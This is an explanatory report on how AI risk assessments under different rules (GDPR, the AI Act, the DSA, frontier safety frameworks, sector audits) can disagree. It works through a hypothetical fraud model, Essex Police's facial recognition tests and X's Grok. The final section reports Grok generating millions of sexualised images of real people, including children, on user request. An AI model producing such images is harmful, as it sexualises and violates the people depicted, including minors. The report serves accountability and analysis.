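# When AI risk assessments under different rules contradict each other

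## The kinds of assessment and how they can disagree

An AI risk assessment is a document in which an organisation sets out the harm an AI system could cause and how it will prevent it. Several sets of rules now call for such assessments, including data protection law, the EU's AI Act, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a California law on the most capable models, and the rules of fields such as hiring, banking and policing. Each is a regime, meaning a set of rules with its own assessment duty, definition of risk and, usually, supervisor.

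One AI system often falls under several sets of rules. A public agency that buys software to score benefit claims may have to write one assessment for the data protection authority and another for the authority that supervises AI products, and it may also hold a certificate from an outside auditor. The verdicts can differ, and whether that means one of them is wrong depends on who wrote each document, what they looked at and how they measured it.

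### Five kinds of assessment

Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it processes personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. This duty applies to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The controller must always carry out a DPIA for large-scale processing of sensitive data and for extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to legal or similarly significant decisions. In the DPIA, the controller describes the processing, judges whether it is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks to the people concerned and lists its safeguards. If a high risk remains despite these safeguards, the controller must consult the data protection authority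 before it starts processing. The authority has up to eight weeks, or fourteen in complex cases, to give written advice, and it can also use its enforcement powers.

The AI Act separates the provider, who develops a system or places it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it, and assigns the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) to the deployer. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the official text, requires public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance to assess a high-risk system before they first use it. The EU has postponed this duty along with the Act's other high-risk rules. Deployers must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks to those groups, the human oversight, and what they will do if harm occurs.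 If a DPIA already covers some of these points, the FRIA complements it. The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises AI products.

The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Zooming in on AI*, calls the FRIA primarily a documentation requirement. Even if a FRIA records serious risks, it does not by itself stop the deployer from using the system, and the firm notes that the AI Act specifies no sanction for failing to carry one out. A DPIA that finds a serious risk therefore has more legal force than a FRIA that finds the same risk.

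The DSA (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022) requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess their systemic risks. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) gives the size threshold as 45 million monthly active users in the EU, or 10% of its population. The provider must examine the whole service, including its algorithms, at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. According to guidance from the European Commission, the provider must adopt mitigation measures tailored to the risks it finds, undergo an independent audit every year, and send the reports to the Commission and a national coordinator. It must also publish the reports within three months of receiving the audit report, but may remove passages if it can justify doing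 so.

A frontier safety framework sets out which severe risks an AI developer tests its most capable models for and what the developer does when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability also needs them during development, and the framework commits the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet that standard. OpenAI's leadership decides on the advice of an internal group, while at Anthropic the chief executive and a designated officer decide. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises a public Risk Report every three to six months but requires outside review only in narrow circumstances, for instance when a report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version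 omits information readers would need to judge the risk.

Developers first wrote these frameworks voluntarily. *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but lets them define their own capability thresholds.

A sector audit checks an AI system against the rules of one field, such as hiring, banking or policing. Outside parties often do these audits, and what they examine varies. An auditor of a hiring tool may compare how often men and women pass the screening, while a bank's reviewers check whether a credit model predicts default.

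| Assessment | Who carries it out | Object | Whose harm counts | Trigger | Who sees the result | After an adverse finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPIA | Controller | A processing operation | People whose data it is | Likely high risk | Data protection authority, if consulted | More safeguards; consultation if high risk remains |
| FRIA | Certain deployers | A use of a high-risk system | Everyone the use is likely to affect | First use | Market surveillance authority | Planned measures; no automatic bar on use |
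| Systemic risk assessment | Platform or search engine | A whole service | Users and society in the EU | Yearly, and before critical new features | Commission, national coordinator, then the public | Duty to mitigate |
| Frontier safety framework | Developer | A model | The public, in cases of mass harm | New capabilities, or a set schedule | Company leadership; the public in part | Stronger safeguards, delay or a halt |
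| Sector audit | Often an outside auditor | A tool in one field | Applicants, borrowers, suspects and so on | The field's own rules | Varies | Varies |

The organisation that wants to use or sell the system writes the assessment itself, except in the sector audit. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) reports that many of those who develop, sell and use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess risks to rights systematically. FRA adds in its press release that self-assessments work only when independent and well-resourced bodies oversee them. Some assessments will therefore disagree because one of them was done badly.

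### What counts as risk

For a DPIA, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes risk as the potential for significant physical, material or non-material harm to individuals, which the controller weighs by likelihood and severity. The AI Act also combines the probability and severity of harm, and considers harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. The DSA uses the same two factors, but for effects across a whole service and the whole EU, including damage to media pluralism and consumer protection, which nobody could detect by looking at one user.

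Even when two rules use the same wording, assessments under them can produce different probabilities. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows how much the probability depends on the event chosen. The chance that one interaction with a system causes harm is usually tiny, but it may be almost certain that at least one interaction will cause harm during the year. Suppose the chance of harm is one in 100,000 per interaction and there are 500,000 independent interactions a year. The yearly probability is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^500,000, or about 99%. Using the same logs, one assessor could rate the harm "remote" for a single claimant while another rates it "almost certain" for the whole caseload.

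Assessments can also differ in how they combine probability with severity. The simplest method, expected risk, multiplies the probability of each possible harm by its severity and adds up the products, or Σ P(E) × s(E). A catastrophic but very unlikely harm can score low on this method. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act instead implies a severity-first approach, in which the assessor considers how grave the harm would be before considering how likely it is. Their best evidence is the Act's ban, with exceptions, on police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public places, which does not depend on any estimate of probability. The severity-first approach is still an interpretation, since the Commission has not presented a specific method of calculation. Gasiola and colleagues warn that the lack of a set method encourages "risk hacking", where a company picks the interpretation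 that suits it. For example, a firm that assigns zero probability to any harm it has never observed has a reason to collect less data.

Frontier safety frameworks start from what a model can do. One test for OpenAI's High threshold in cybersecurity is whether a model can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets; the company considers the likelihood of severe harm when it judges its safeguards. Definitions also differ in how much harm they require. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as existential threats, and says in a footnote that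 it addresses the statutory definition in separate compliance documents. A model that gave expert help with a chemical attack on 200 people could therefore be correctly assessed as posing a catastrophic risk under California law but not a risk of severe harm under OpenAI's definition.

### Product safety and rights

Fazlioglu's *EU AI Act*, a comparison of the AI Act with the GDPR for the privacy association IAPP, describes the AI Act as product safety regulation with some concern for individual rights, and the GDPR as a law that directly enshrines rights. Product-safety rules sort goods by intended purpose, impose requirements on the dangerous ones and tolerate the remaining risk once it is low enough. A DPIA assesses whether a particular processing operation is necessary and proportionate at all, a test that a product can fail even if it works perfectly.

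The two laws can therefore rank one system differently. Suppose a benefits office uses software that only sorts scanned medical letters into folders. Public benefits are among the areas on the AI Act's high-risk list, but Article 6(3) of the Act allows a listed system to escape the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. The sorter may well end up as minimal risk. Under the GDPR the same office is processing health data on a large scale, which makes a DPIA compulsory. Or take a model that controls pressure in a city's water network. As a safety component of critical infrastructure it is high-risk under the AI Act, yet it may touch no personal data, in which case nobody owes a DPIA. (Nobody owes a FRIA either, because Article 27 exempts critical infrastructure.)

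The GDPR also scales its duties to risk, and the AI Act prohibits some practices outright, so the contrast between them is easy to overstate. Gasiola and colleagues read the AI Act as a double balancing exercise. Legislators weigh potential harm to rights against the system's purpose, then weigh the risk reduction from regulation against its cost to companies and authorities. This balancing is how the Act can ban emotion recognition at work but still permit it for medical or safety reasons. Some legal scholars object that nobody can measure harm to a fundamental right. Gasiola and colleagues reply that an assessor can rank interferences by gravity without putting a number on them, much as courts do when they decide that one right outweighs another. This is a reasonable answer to the measurement objection, but it does less to address incentives, because the company doing the ranking often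 prefers a low rank.

In practice, the two laws mostly apply to the same systems. A&O Shearman points out that high-risk systems that affect individuals typically process personal data, so a deployer who must carry out a FRIA will probably have to carry out a DPIA too.

### Three kinds of disagreement

In a direct contradiction, two assessments give incompatible answers to the same question about the same version and use of a system. In an apparent contradiction, two verdicts look opposed but answer different questions, so both can be right. An uncovered risk is one that no assessment examined, because each left it out of scope or assumed another covered it.

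One invented system can illustrate all of them. A welfare agency runs a fraud model over 100,000 benefit claims, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. The model flags 3,000 claims: 1,000 fraudulent ones and 2,000 honest ones. It misses the other 1,000 frauds. That makes 3,000 errors, or 97% accuracy, and the model passes an audit that demands 95%. (A model that flagged nobody would score 98%, which suggests how little such a figure can reveal when fraud is rare.)

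The agency then writes its FRIA, which breaks the errors down by group. The model wrongly flagged 1,000 of the 9,800 honest claims filed by people born abroad, about 10%, and 1,000 of the 88,200 filed by everyone else, about 1%. The FRIA concludes that the model creates a serious risk of discrimination. This doesn't contradict the auditor's pass, because the auditor measured overall accuracy and the FRIA measured wrongful flags by group. Both calculations are correct.

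Now suppose that the agency's DPIA covers the same version and the same claims, and states that the model wrongly flags people born abroad no more often than others. The FRIA states that it wrongly flags them nine times as often. This is a direct contradiction. At least one of the statements is false, even though the two documents have different purposes, and someone has to recheck the data. The DPIA's statement may have come from the vendor's brochure.

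Caseworkers stop payments as soon as a flag appears, and families go without money for weeks before anyone opens the file. The audit covered the model's output but not payments. The DPIA treated suspension as a matter for benefits law. The FRIA described human oversight according to the provider's instructions for use, as Article 27 requires, and those instructions assume that a caseworker reviews each flag before acting on it. The three documents do not conflict on this point, since none of them mentions it. A more careful FRIA would have caught the problem, because Article 27 also requires a description of the deployer's own processes.

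OpenAI made a scope decision of this sort when it revised its Preparedness Framework. It announced that it would handle persuasion risks outside the framework, through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Persuasion remains covered under this arrangement unless the people working on those measures assume that the framework's testers are still looking at it.

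### Six things to compare

Before calling two verdicts contradictory, a reader should check whether they match on six points.

1. System version. Retraining or a new safeguard can change a result. SB 53 requires developers to publish a new transparency report when they release a substantially modified model.
2. Use. The fraud model might do little harm when it decides which files a caseworker reads first, and a great deal when it decides whose payments stop.
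3. Population. A DPIA centres on the people whose data the controller processes. A FRIA extends to everyone the system affects, which could include a claimant's children even if no database holds their names.
4. Metric. Overall accuracy, wrongful flags by group and the share of fraud detected are different quantities, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.
5. Threshold. Two assessors may agree that an attack could injure 200 people and still disagree about whether that is catastrophic, because one has a limit of 50 and the other has a limit in the thousands.
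6. Date. In August 2026 Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI's model Astra had neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On September 1, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company announced that after more evaluations it believed Astra met that threshold. The verdict changed within two weeks because the evidence had grown.

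If two assessments differ on any of these points, the contradiction is probably only apparent, provided the difference is large enough to explain the gap between the verdicts. Two accuracy tests run a week apart on an unchanged model and the same claims should agree, and the difference in date would not explain a disagreement. If all six points match and the verdicts are still incompatible, the contradiction is direct. This comparison cannot reveal uncovered risks, because it starts with two verdicts on something that was examined. To find those risks, a reader has to compare the scope of each assessment with how the organisation actually uses the system.

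## Facial recognition in British policing

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find. The software scores how alike two faces are and alerts an operator if the score reaches a set threshold. The operator then compares the pictures and may send an officer to stop the person. Essex Police began regular deployments in August 2024, and two teams tested its software the following year. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found it significantly more likely to recognise Black people than others. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a test by the UK's measurement institute, showed no significant difference between ethnic groups. The force paused its deployments for more than seven months, then resumed them at the same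 threshold.

### Missed people and false alerts

Testers describe these systems with two rates. The true positive identification rate, or detection rate, is the share of watchlisted people passing the camera whom the software correctly matches. The false positive identification rate, or false alert rate, is the share of people not on the watchlist who set off an alert. Suppose 20,010 people pass the camera and ten of them are on the watchlist. If the software correctly matches nine of the ten and raises alerts for two people who are not on the watchlist, its detection rate is 90% and its false alert rate is 2 in 20,000, or 0.01%.

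Raising the threshold lowers both rates. The software compares every face with every picture on the watchlist, so a list ten times as long produces about ten times as many false alerts. The College of Policing, which writes professional guidance for forces, suggests that fewer than 1 in 1,000 people should set off a false alert in most operations.

The software's detection rate and false alert rate can both differ by race, and these differences harm different people. If the software detects Black men more reliably than white men, a wanted Black man is more likely to be caught than a wanted white man who walks down the same street. If it raises more false alerts for Black women, officers will stop more Black women who have done nothing.

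### What Essex knew when it started

British public bodies have a continuing duty under the Equality Act 2010 to consider how their work affects people of different races, sexes and ages. Police forces record this in an equality impact assessment, which is separate from the DPIA. The current Essex version, *Equality impact assessment* (Ashby, Housego and Jennings, 2026), is the fourth since 2023.

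When Essex chose its system, there was no mandatory national test, so the force asked the supplier for independent evidence. The software came from Corsight, an Israeli company, which provided results it attributed to two American government tests from 2022. One set, credited to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gave false match rates from 0.0005 for white women to 0.0011 for Black women. Ashby and colleagues present the gap as a "bias differential" of 0.0006, or six in 10,000 comparisons. As a ratio, the same figures mean the software falsely matched Black women 2.2 times as often as white women.

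These rates also apply to a single comparison between two photographs. Essex compares each face with about 2,000 pictures. At a rate of 0.0011 per comparison, and treating the comparisons as independent, nearly nine in ten Black women walking past would set off a false alert. The force must therefore use a much stricter setting, and the NIST figures give no direct evidence of how evenly the software performs at that setting.

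In May 2025 the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained an earlier version of the assessment. According to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, experts called it incoherent and objected that it relied on tests of different algorithms used by other forces. NIST held no information to support the accuracy figures that Corsight had cited. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that Essex had said it would set its threshold at 0.6 or above to treat ethnic groups evenly, but that this number came from a test of NEC's NeoFace, the software used in London and South Wales. Different companies' algorithms don't share a common scoring scale, so a threshold tested on NeoFace can't be assumed to work the same way on Corsight's software.

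Over two days in July 2024, Essex tested the software itself on police officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities and recorded no false alerts at a threshold of 45. It then chose 55 for extra caution. Ashby and colleagues give no sample size for this trial and no results by ethnic group, so it supports the claim that the equipment worked but provides little evidence about bias. The 2026 assessment still reproduces Corsight's figures, but it now includes two independent tests and acknowledges that thresholds are specific to each piece of software. It also cites Corsight's certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI.

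The force's data protection paperwork had a different weakness, which was that it underestimated how many people the cameras would scan. Essex Police's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2024), a screening form from two weeks before the first deployment, estimated that the processing would affect 1,000 to 5,000 people, although the form also had a box for "More than 5000". On one day that October the cameras scanned 39,401 faces in Southend, and by the 2026 equality assessment the total had reached 2,586,230, though many people will have walked past more than once. The adviser who reviewed the form ordered a full DPIA anyway, so the low estimate did not prevent one. But whether the processing is proportionate depends heavily on whether the cameras will scan a few thousand people or much of a county.

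### The Cambridge test

Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge ran the field test for Essex in February 2025. They had 188 actors walk past cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford during live deployments. The actors varied in age, sex and ethnicity, and the researchers knew which of them were on the watchlist, so they could count the people the software missed as well as those it found. Police can't normally count the misses, because a wanted person who walks past undetected leaves no record.

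At the operational threshold of 55, the software correctly identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist. It identified men more often than women. It also identified Black participants more often than others, a statistically significant difference. According to Ashby and colleagues, if 100 Black people and 100 white people on the watchlist had passed the camera, the software would have identified about ten more of the Black people. Cambridge suggested lowering the threshold so the software would identify more people in every group.

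False identifications were rare. *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that the software misidentified six people, four of whom were Black, although only one in four participants was. The researchers thought this "unlikely to be due to chance alone". The evidence for that is modest: if the software picked its six mistakes at random from a group that was a quarter Black, at least four would be Black about 4% of the time. Six people are also too few for a reliable estimate of the size of the disparity. The article does not give the threshold at which the mistakes occurred, which matters because a threshold well below 55 produces errors that Essex would not see on the street.

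The statistical significance of the detection result should also be treated with caution. A quarter of the 188 participants, or 47 people, were Black. If each actor had walked past the camera once, a ten-point gap with so few people would fall well short of significance. The Cambridge finding therefore probably depends on repeated walks, or on a statistical model that adjusts for other differences between participants. Repeated walks by one person are not independent evidence, because someone with an easily recognised face will be easy to recognise every time.

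Bland thought the finding serious enough to pursue. He told Wilding and Booth that an offender who passes cameras set up as they were in Essex is more likely to be identified if he or she is Black. This matters even though everyone in the comparison was on the watchlist, because wanted white people are more likely to be missed. If police detect one group more reliably than another, they will enforce the law more heavily against that group even when both offend at the same rate.

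### The pause and the regulator's audit

Essex stopped its deployments on 26 August 2025, and its documents give two reasons. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition*, a summary of both tests, attributes the pause to the Cambridge findings. Ashby and colleagues also list the pause among the responses to those findings, but elsewhere in their assessment they write that it followed three false alerts in nine days. Both could have contributed.

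On 18 August the software falsely matched a passer-by to a picture of only 1.9 kilobytes, which it should have rejected. On 23 August it made a false match to a reasonable picture, with a score of 55.19, barely over the threshold. On 26 August it falsely matched somebody to a side-on photograph of a missing child, with a score of 75.46. That photograph was 216 kilobytes, more than twice the recommended size. Essex Police nevertheless blames poor-quality images for every false alert it has recorded. A side profile may count as a poor image, but the new minimum of 100 pixels for a face would not necessarily exclude one, and raising the threshold to 60 or 65 would not have prevented the alert on 26 August.

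The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audited the force that November. In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the ICO confirmed that Essex had already paused after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, and that it was still working with the force on those risks. Biometric Update reports that the ICO found a "reasonable" level of assurance that live facial recognition complied with data protection law, and a "high" level for retrospective searches, in which police compare a still image with a database after the event.

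The auditors gave Essex a "reasonable" rating in the same month that the force was consulting its ethics advisers about racial bias. The rating is compatible with the Cambridge finding because the auditors were examining how the force governs personal data, including whether staff recorded and escalated risks, and Essex had escalated the risk of bias to its facial recognition board. The rating does not measure how evenly the algorithm works or whether the deployments are worth the intrusion. On the second question, Big Brother Watch drew attention to another part of the Cambridge research, which found no noticeable effect on crime during or after deployments. Essex can answer that it uses the cameras to locate particular people and that they had led to 120 arrests before the pause.

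The ICO also recommended that all forces test routinely for bias, including bias that comes from who is on the watchlist. Essex says it collects demographic data on its watchlists only for occasional special analyses, such as the Cambridge research. Local Government Lawyer reports that the ICO made 107 recommendations across the five forces it audited, and that the forces accepted all of them at least in part.

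### The National Physical Laboratory test

The National Physical Laboratory tested Corsight's Apollo 4 on recordings from five police deployments in the summer of 2022, four in London and one in Cardiff. It had already used the same recordings to test NEC's algorithm. During the deployments, 401 people, mostly actors plus a group of police cadets, walked past the cameras about ten times each, for a total of nearly 4,000 walks. The laboratory ran the recordings against a watchlist of 180,000 faces, divided equally among Asian, Black and white people, and then estimated the false alert rates for lists of 18,000 and 1,800 faces. The smallest list is close in size to the one Essex uses, which has about 2,000 faces.

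At threshold 55, the software detected 89% of watchlisted people. The rates were 90.8% for Black people, 90.7% for Asian people and 87.6% for white people. Black men had the highest rate, at 94.3%, and white men the lowest, at 86.5%. The laboratory calculated a p-value of 0.15 for the differences among the six groups by ethnicity and sex. This means that if the true detection rates were equal, differences at least this large would appear in about 15% of such tests. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when that figure is below 5%.

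Three people set off all seven false alerts at this threshold. None of them was white, but three people are far too few for a comparison. At lower thresholds, false alerts became common enough to reveal a pattern.

| Threshold | Detection, Black men | Detection, white men | False alerts in total | False alert rate, Black women | False alert rate, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 97% | 92% | 48 | 5.02% | 0% |
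| 50 | 96% | 89% | 21 | 2.67% | 0% |
| 55 | 94% | 86% | 7 | 0.83% | 0% |
| 60 | 92% | 83% | 2 | 0.33% | 0% |
| 63 | 87% | 80% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

These figures are for the list of 180,000, so false alert rates in Essex should be roughly ninety times lower. Differences between groups were statistically significant at thresholds of 50 and below. At 40, the lowest threshold for which the laboratory gives a full breakdown, the rate was 10.24% for Black women, compared with 0.24% for white women.

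The laboratory judges the algorithm "equitable" overall at thresholds of 55, 60, and 61 and above, while Essex's summary gives the thresholds as 55, 60 and 65. The laboratory counts a difference against the algorithm only if it is both statistically significant and large enough to matter to the people affected, which it judges by the College of Policing's figure of 1 in 1,000. At threshold 50 and with 18,000 pictures, Black women would set off false alerts at a rate of about 0.27%, which fails this test. With 1,800 pictures the rate falls to about 0.027%, and the laboratory calls the same algorithm equitable at the same threshold, although the disparity between Black and white women is proportionally just as large.

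### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

A significance test assesses whether chance alone could plausibly produce a gap of a given size. The result depends on the number of people tested as well as the size of the gap. Suppose a system detects 60% of one group and 45% of another, with 50 people in each. The combined detection rate is 52.5%, and the standard error of the difference is the square root of 0.525 × 0.475 × (1/50 + 1/50), or about 0.10. Dividing the gap of 0.15 by this gives a z-score of about 1.5, which is below the conventional cut-off of 1.96, so the tester reports no significant difference.

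With 200 people in each group and the same percentages, the standard error halves to about 0.05 and z doubles to about 3.0. The tester now reports a highly significant difference, although the system has not changed. The smaller trial had too few people to distinguish a 15-point gap from chance.

Measuring rare errors requires even larger samples. If 188 people who are not on any watchlist each walked past a camera once and nobody set off an alert, the system's true false alert rate could still be as high as about 1.6%, sixteen times the national standard of 0.1%. At that rate, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no false alerts in 188 independent trials. (This example is hypothetical, as the Cambridge team did record misidentifications.) A tester who saw no false alerts would need about 3,000 independent people to show with 95% confidence that a system meets the standard. Neither test of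 the Essex software had that many, and a comparison between ethnic groups needs large numbers in each group.

The National Physical Laboratory's detection result can be checked in a similar way, because its report gives a standard error for each group. The gap between Black men and white men is 7.8 points, with a z-score of about 3.1, well over the cut-off. Picking the most extreme of fifteen possible pairs after seeing the results isn't quite fair, but multiplying the p-value by fifteen to correct for this still gives about 0.04, just under the 5% limit. It was reasonable for the laboratory to test all six groups together, but doing so diluted this gap with several small ones.

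There is also reason to think that the software is responsible for less than the full 7.8 points. More Black participants came to Piccadilly Circus on 28 July 2022 than to the other deployments, and detection that day was 93%, against 84% at Oxford Street three weeks earlier. The laboratory acknowledges that this contributed to the differences between ethnic groups. Better light or a better camera angle at Piccadilly Circus would have raised the average detection rate for Black participants even if the software worked equally well for every ethnic group.

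### Whether the two tests contradict each other

The six-item comparison gives a mixed picture.

| Item | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System version | Corsight software; the equality assessment gives no version | Corsight Apollo 4 | Unclear |
| Use | Live cameras on police vans | Replayed footage of live deployments | Partly |
| Population | 188 actors in Chelmsford | 401 actors and cadets in London and Cardiff | No |
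| Metric | Detection rate, Black participants against others | Detection rate across three ethnic groups, or six by sex and ethnicity | Partly |
| Threshold | 55 | 55, among others | Yes |
| Date | February 2025 | Software run on footage from 2022 | No |

The overall detection rates suggest that these differences matter. At the same nominal threshold, one team found 50.7% of the people it was looking for and the other found 89%. That gap of 38 points is much larger than any that either team found between ethnic groups. Weather and location probably explain some of it, but detection varied by only nine points across the laboratory's own five deployments. The participants in 2022 were told not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera, which would have helped. The software version or the camera set-up may account for the rest.

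The two findings on race therefore do not directly contradict each other. Cambridge found a gap too large to put down to chance in its sample, and the laboratory found a gap in the same direction that its chosen test could not distinguish from chance. Together, the results make it more likely that the software recognises Black men best, because two teams testing different people in different places saw the same pattern.

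The Data Ethics Committee, which advises public services in Essex, sensibly advised the force not to ignore either test and to bring the two teams together to work out why their results differed, according to the *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) published by ecda, the county's data analytics body. In its published account of what it did next, the force describes consulting its supplier, the committee and the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, Paul Taylor, but mentions no such meeting.

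The direct contradictions in the Essex case are within the force's own accounts. Ashby and colleagues write that Cambridge "determined" that the algorithm performs equitably at 55, but several pages later they list the disparities that Cambridge found at 55. They also report that Cambridge found no disparity in incorrect identifications, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' comment about the four Black people among the six whom the software misidentified.

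The force's figures for false alerts conflict too. Its website and its equality assessment both list four false alerts in 76 deployments, but the website gives the number of faces scanned as "more than 108,000" and the assessment gives it as 2,586,230. The website also gives the chance of a false alert as less than 0.2%, "equating to" fewer than one in 57,000, but 0.2% is one in 500. The two numbers come from the laboratory's results for different watchlists, one with 180,000 faces and the other with 1,800. A reader who relied on the 0.2% figure would conclude that Essex might be breaching the national standard, although its actual record is far better.

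### The choice of threshold and the return to the streets

Cambridge suggested a lower threshold, but the force decided to stay at 55. In the laboratory's table, lowering the threshold from 60 to 45 narrows the detection gap between Black and white men from nine points to five, but it also increases false alerts, which fall mainly on Black women. More data would only partly settle the disagreement about what to do, because somebody still has to decide which inequality is worse. This difficulty is common when fairness measures cannot all be met.

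Taylor advised Essex against going below 50 without an exceptional operational need, and against going above 55 because the software would miss more dangerous offenders. He thought the force could move to 51, but that an extra 1.7% in identifications was not necessarily worth a 0.23% increase in false alarms. The 0.23% figure appears to be for the watchlist of 180,000. On a list of 2,000, the increase would be about 0.0026 percentage points, or one extra false alert for every 39,000 people who walk past. The argument for 51 is therefore stronger than the advice suggests, at least for overall numbers, but this does not answer the objection that Black women would bear most of the extra errors.

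Essex also checked the outcomes of its past alerts and found no disparity between groups in stops or arrests. This is useful evidence about how officers behave once the software has flagged someone, but it cannot resolve Bland's concern because the data does not include the people the software missed. The force told its ethics advisers that it could not determine who those people were, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) of 20 November.

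Deployments resumed in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* gives Corsight's figures since then: 353,000 faces scanned, 57 arrests and no false matches. If those scans were independent, the underlying false alert rate is very probably below 1 in 100,000, well within the national standard. Officers can still stop the wrong person after a correct match, and the deployment log on the force's website lists one "incorrect intervention" on a day with no incorrect alerts.

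Essex Police's new procedure, in effect since April, requires quarterly reviews of the people officers stop after an alert. Under the same procedure, senior officers are to set the threshold at or above the level where no bias is detected, unless the intelligence case justifies a lower one (Essex Police, 2026). A threshold of 55 would not meet that condition on the Cambridge evidence. The force says that it does, based on the National Physical Laboratory's significance test.

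Corsight told Essex that it had changed the algorithm to reduce the disparity Cambridge found and was working on further improvements. Each change makes both tests slightly less informative about the software now on the vans. By June 2026 Essex was advertising deployments in Southend and Clacton, and Kent Police has adopted a joint policy that extends the system to a second county.

### The Police National Database

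British police also use facial recognition to search for a suspect after a crime, for instance with a still from a shop's camera. Many of these searches go through the Police National Database, an intelligence system that the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council provide to forces across the country. The National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm used for these searches, Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5, in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

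The reported false positive rates were 5.5% for Black subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 0.04% for white subjects. At those rates, if police ran 10,000 searches for each group using photographs of people who were not in the database, the software would wrongly offer a match in 550 searches for Black subjects, 400 for Asian subjects and four for white subjects. This is a difference of about a hundredfold in how often the software points to the wrong person, whereas the argument in Essex was about a gap of a few points in how often it detected people the police wanted.

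The rates apply to a permissive match threshold, and police argued against a stricter one. A higher threshold removes correct candidates along with wrong ones, and a search that returns no candidates gives a detective no lead. A permissive threshold also looks safer when a trained officer reviews each candidate, as is supposed to happen. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test, all users of the database receive College of Policing training. This review's value as a safeguard depends on how well the officer can tell similar faces apart, and the software selects candidates because they resemble the person in the search image. Wilding and Booth describe a man whom police arrested for a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited, after retrospective facial recognition software confused him with another man of South Asian heritage.

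The laboratory's report for the Home Office and the Office of the Policing Chief Scientific Adviser is dated October 2025. The Home Office published its summary on 4 December. The ICO then complained that nobody had told it about the bias. Its complaint points to a different problem from the one in Essex. A competent body had measured the risk, but the regulator responsible for checking police use of personal data did not have the measurement.

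The ICO found reasonable assurance in Leicestershire Police's retrospective facial recognition and recommended, among other things, that the force document its use of the national database. Such an audit can establish whether a force trains its staff and keeps proper records, but a force can do both and still run its searches on a national algorithm that misidentifies Black people far more often than white people. A local DPIA can assess that risk only if the Home Office shares the error rates.

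The Home Office is responding by moving to different software, an algorithm from the company Idemia that it intends to use in a new national facial matching service. Its *Summary* (2025) of another laboratory test, published on the same day, covers this algorithm. In March 2026 the ICO's deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, said that the regulator was still examining the bias in the existing algorithm.

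## Grok on X: a platform assessment that left out its chatbot

Grok is a chatbot that xAI develops and that X, formerly Twitter, has built into its social network. Elon Musk controls both companies. Users can address Grok in a public post, and it replies publicly in the same thread. On 29 December 2025, X added a feature that edited photographs on request. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) includes prompts people used on pictures of real people, such as "put her in a bikini". Within days, users had made very large numbers of sexualised images of women and children.

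Four months earlier, X had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as a low remaining risk in its yearly systemic risk assessment under the DSA. The public version of that assessment does not mention Grok.

### How many images Grok made

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that researches online abuse. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made on X between 29 December and 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised. The New York Times (2026) reports that 101 in the sample were sexualised images of children. Each sampled image represents about 230 on the platform, which gives roughly three million sexualised images in total and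 23,000 of children.

Because the random sample was so large, the sampling error on the three million figure is only about 1%. The estimate for children is based on 101 images, so its margin is wider, from about 19,000 to 28,000 at 95% confidence. Neither margin accounts for classification errors, such as software mistaking a young adult for a child. CCDH also cautioned that it had not examined the original photographs or the prompts and had not determined consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the three million images may therefore show adults who consented to them.

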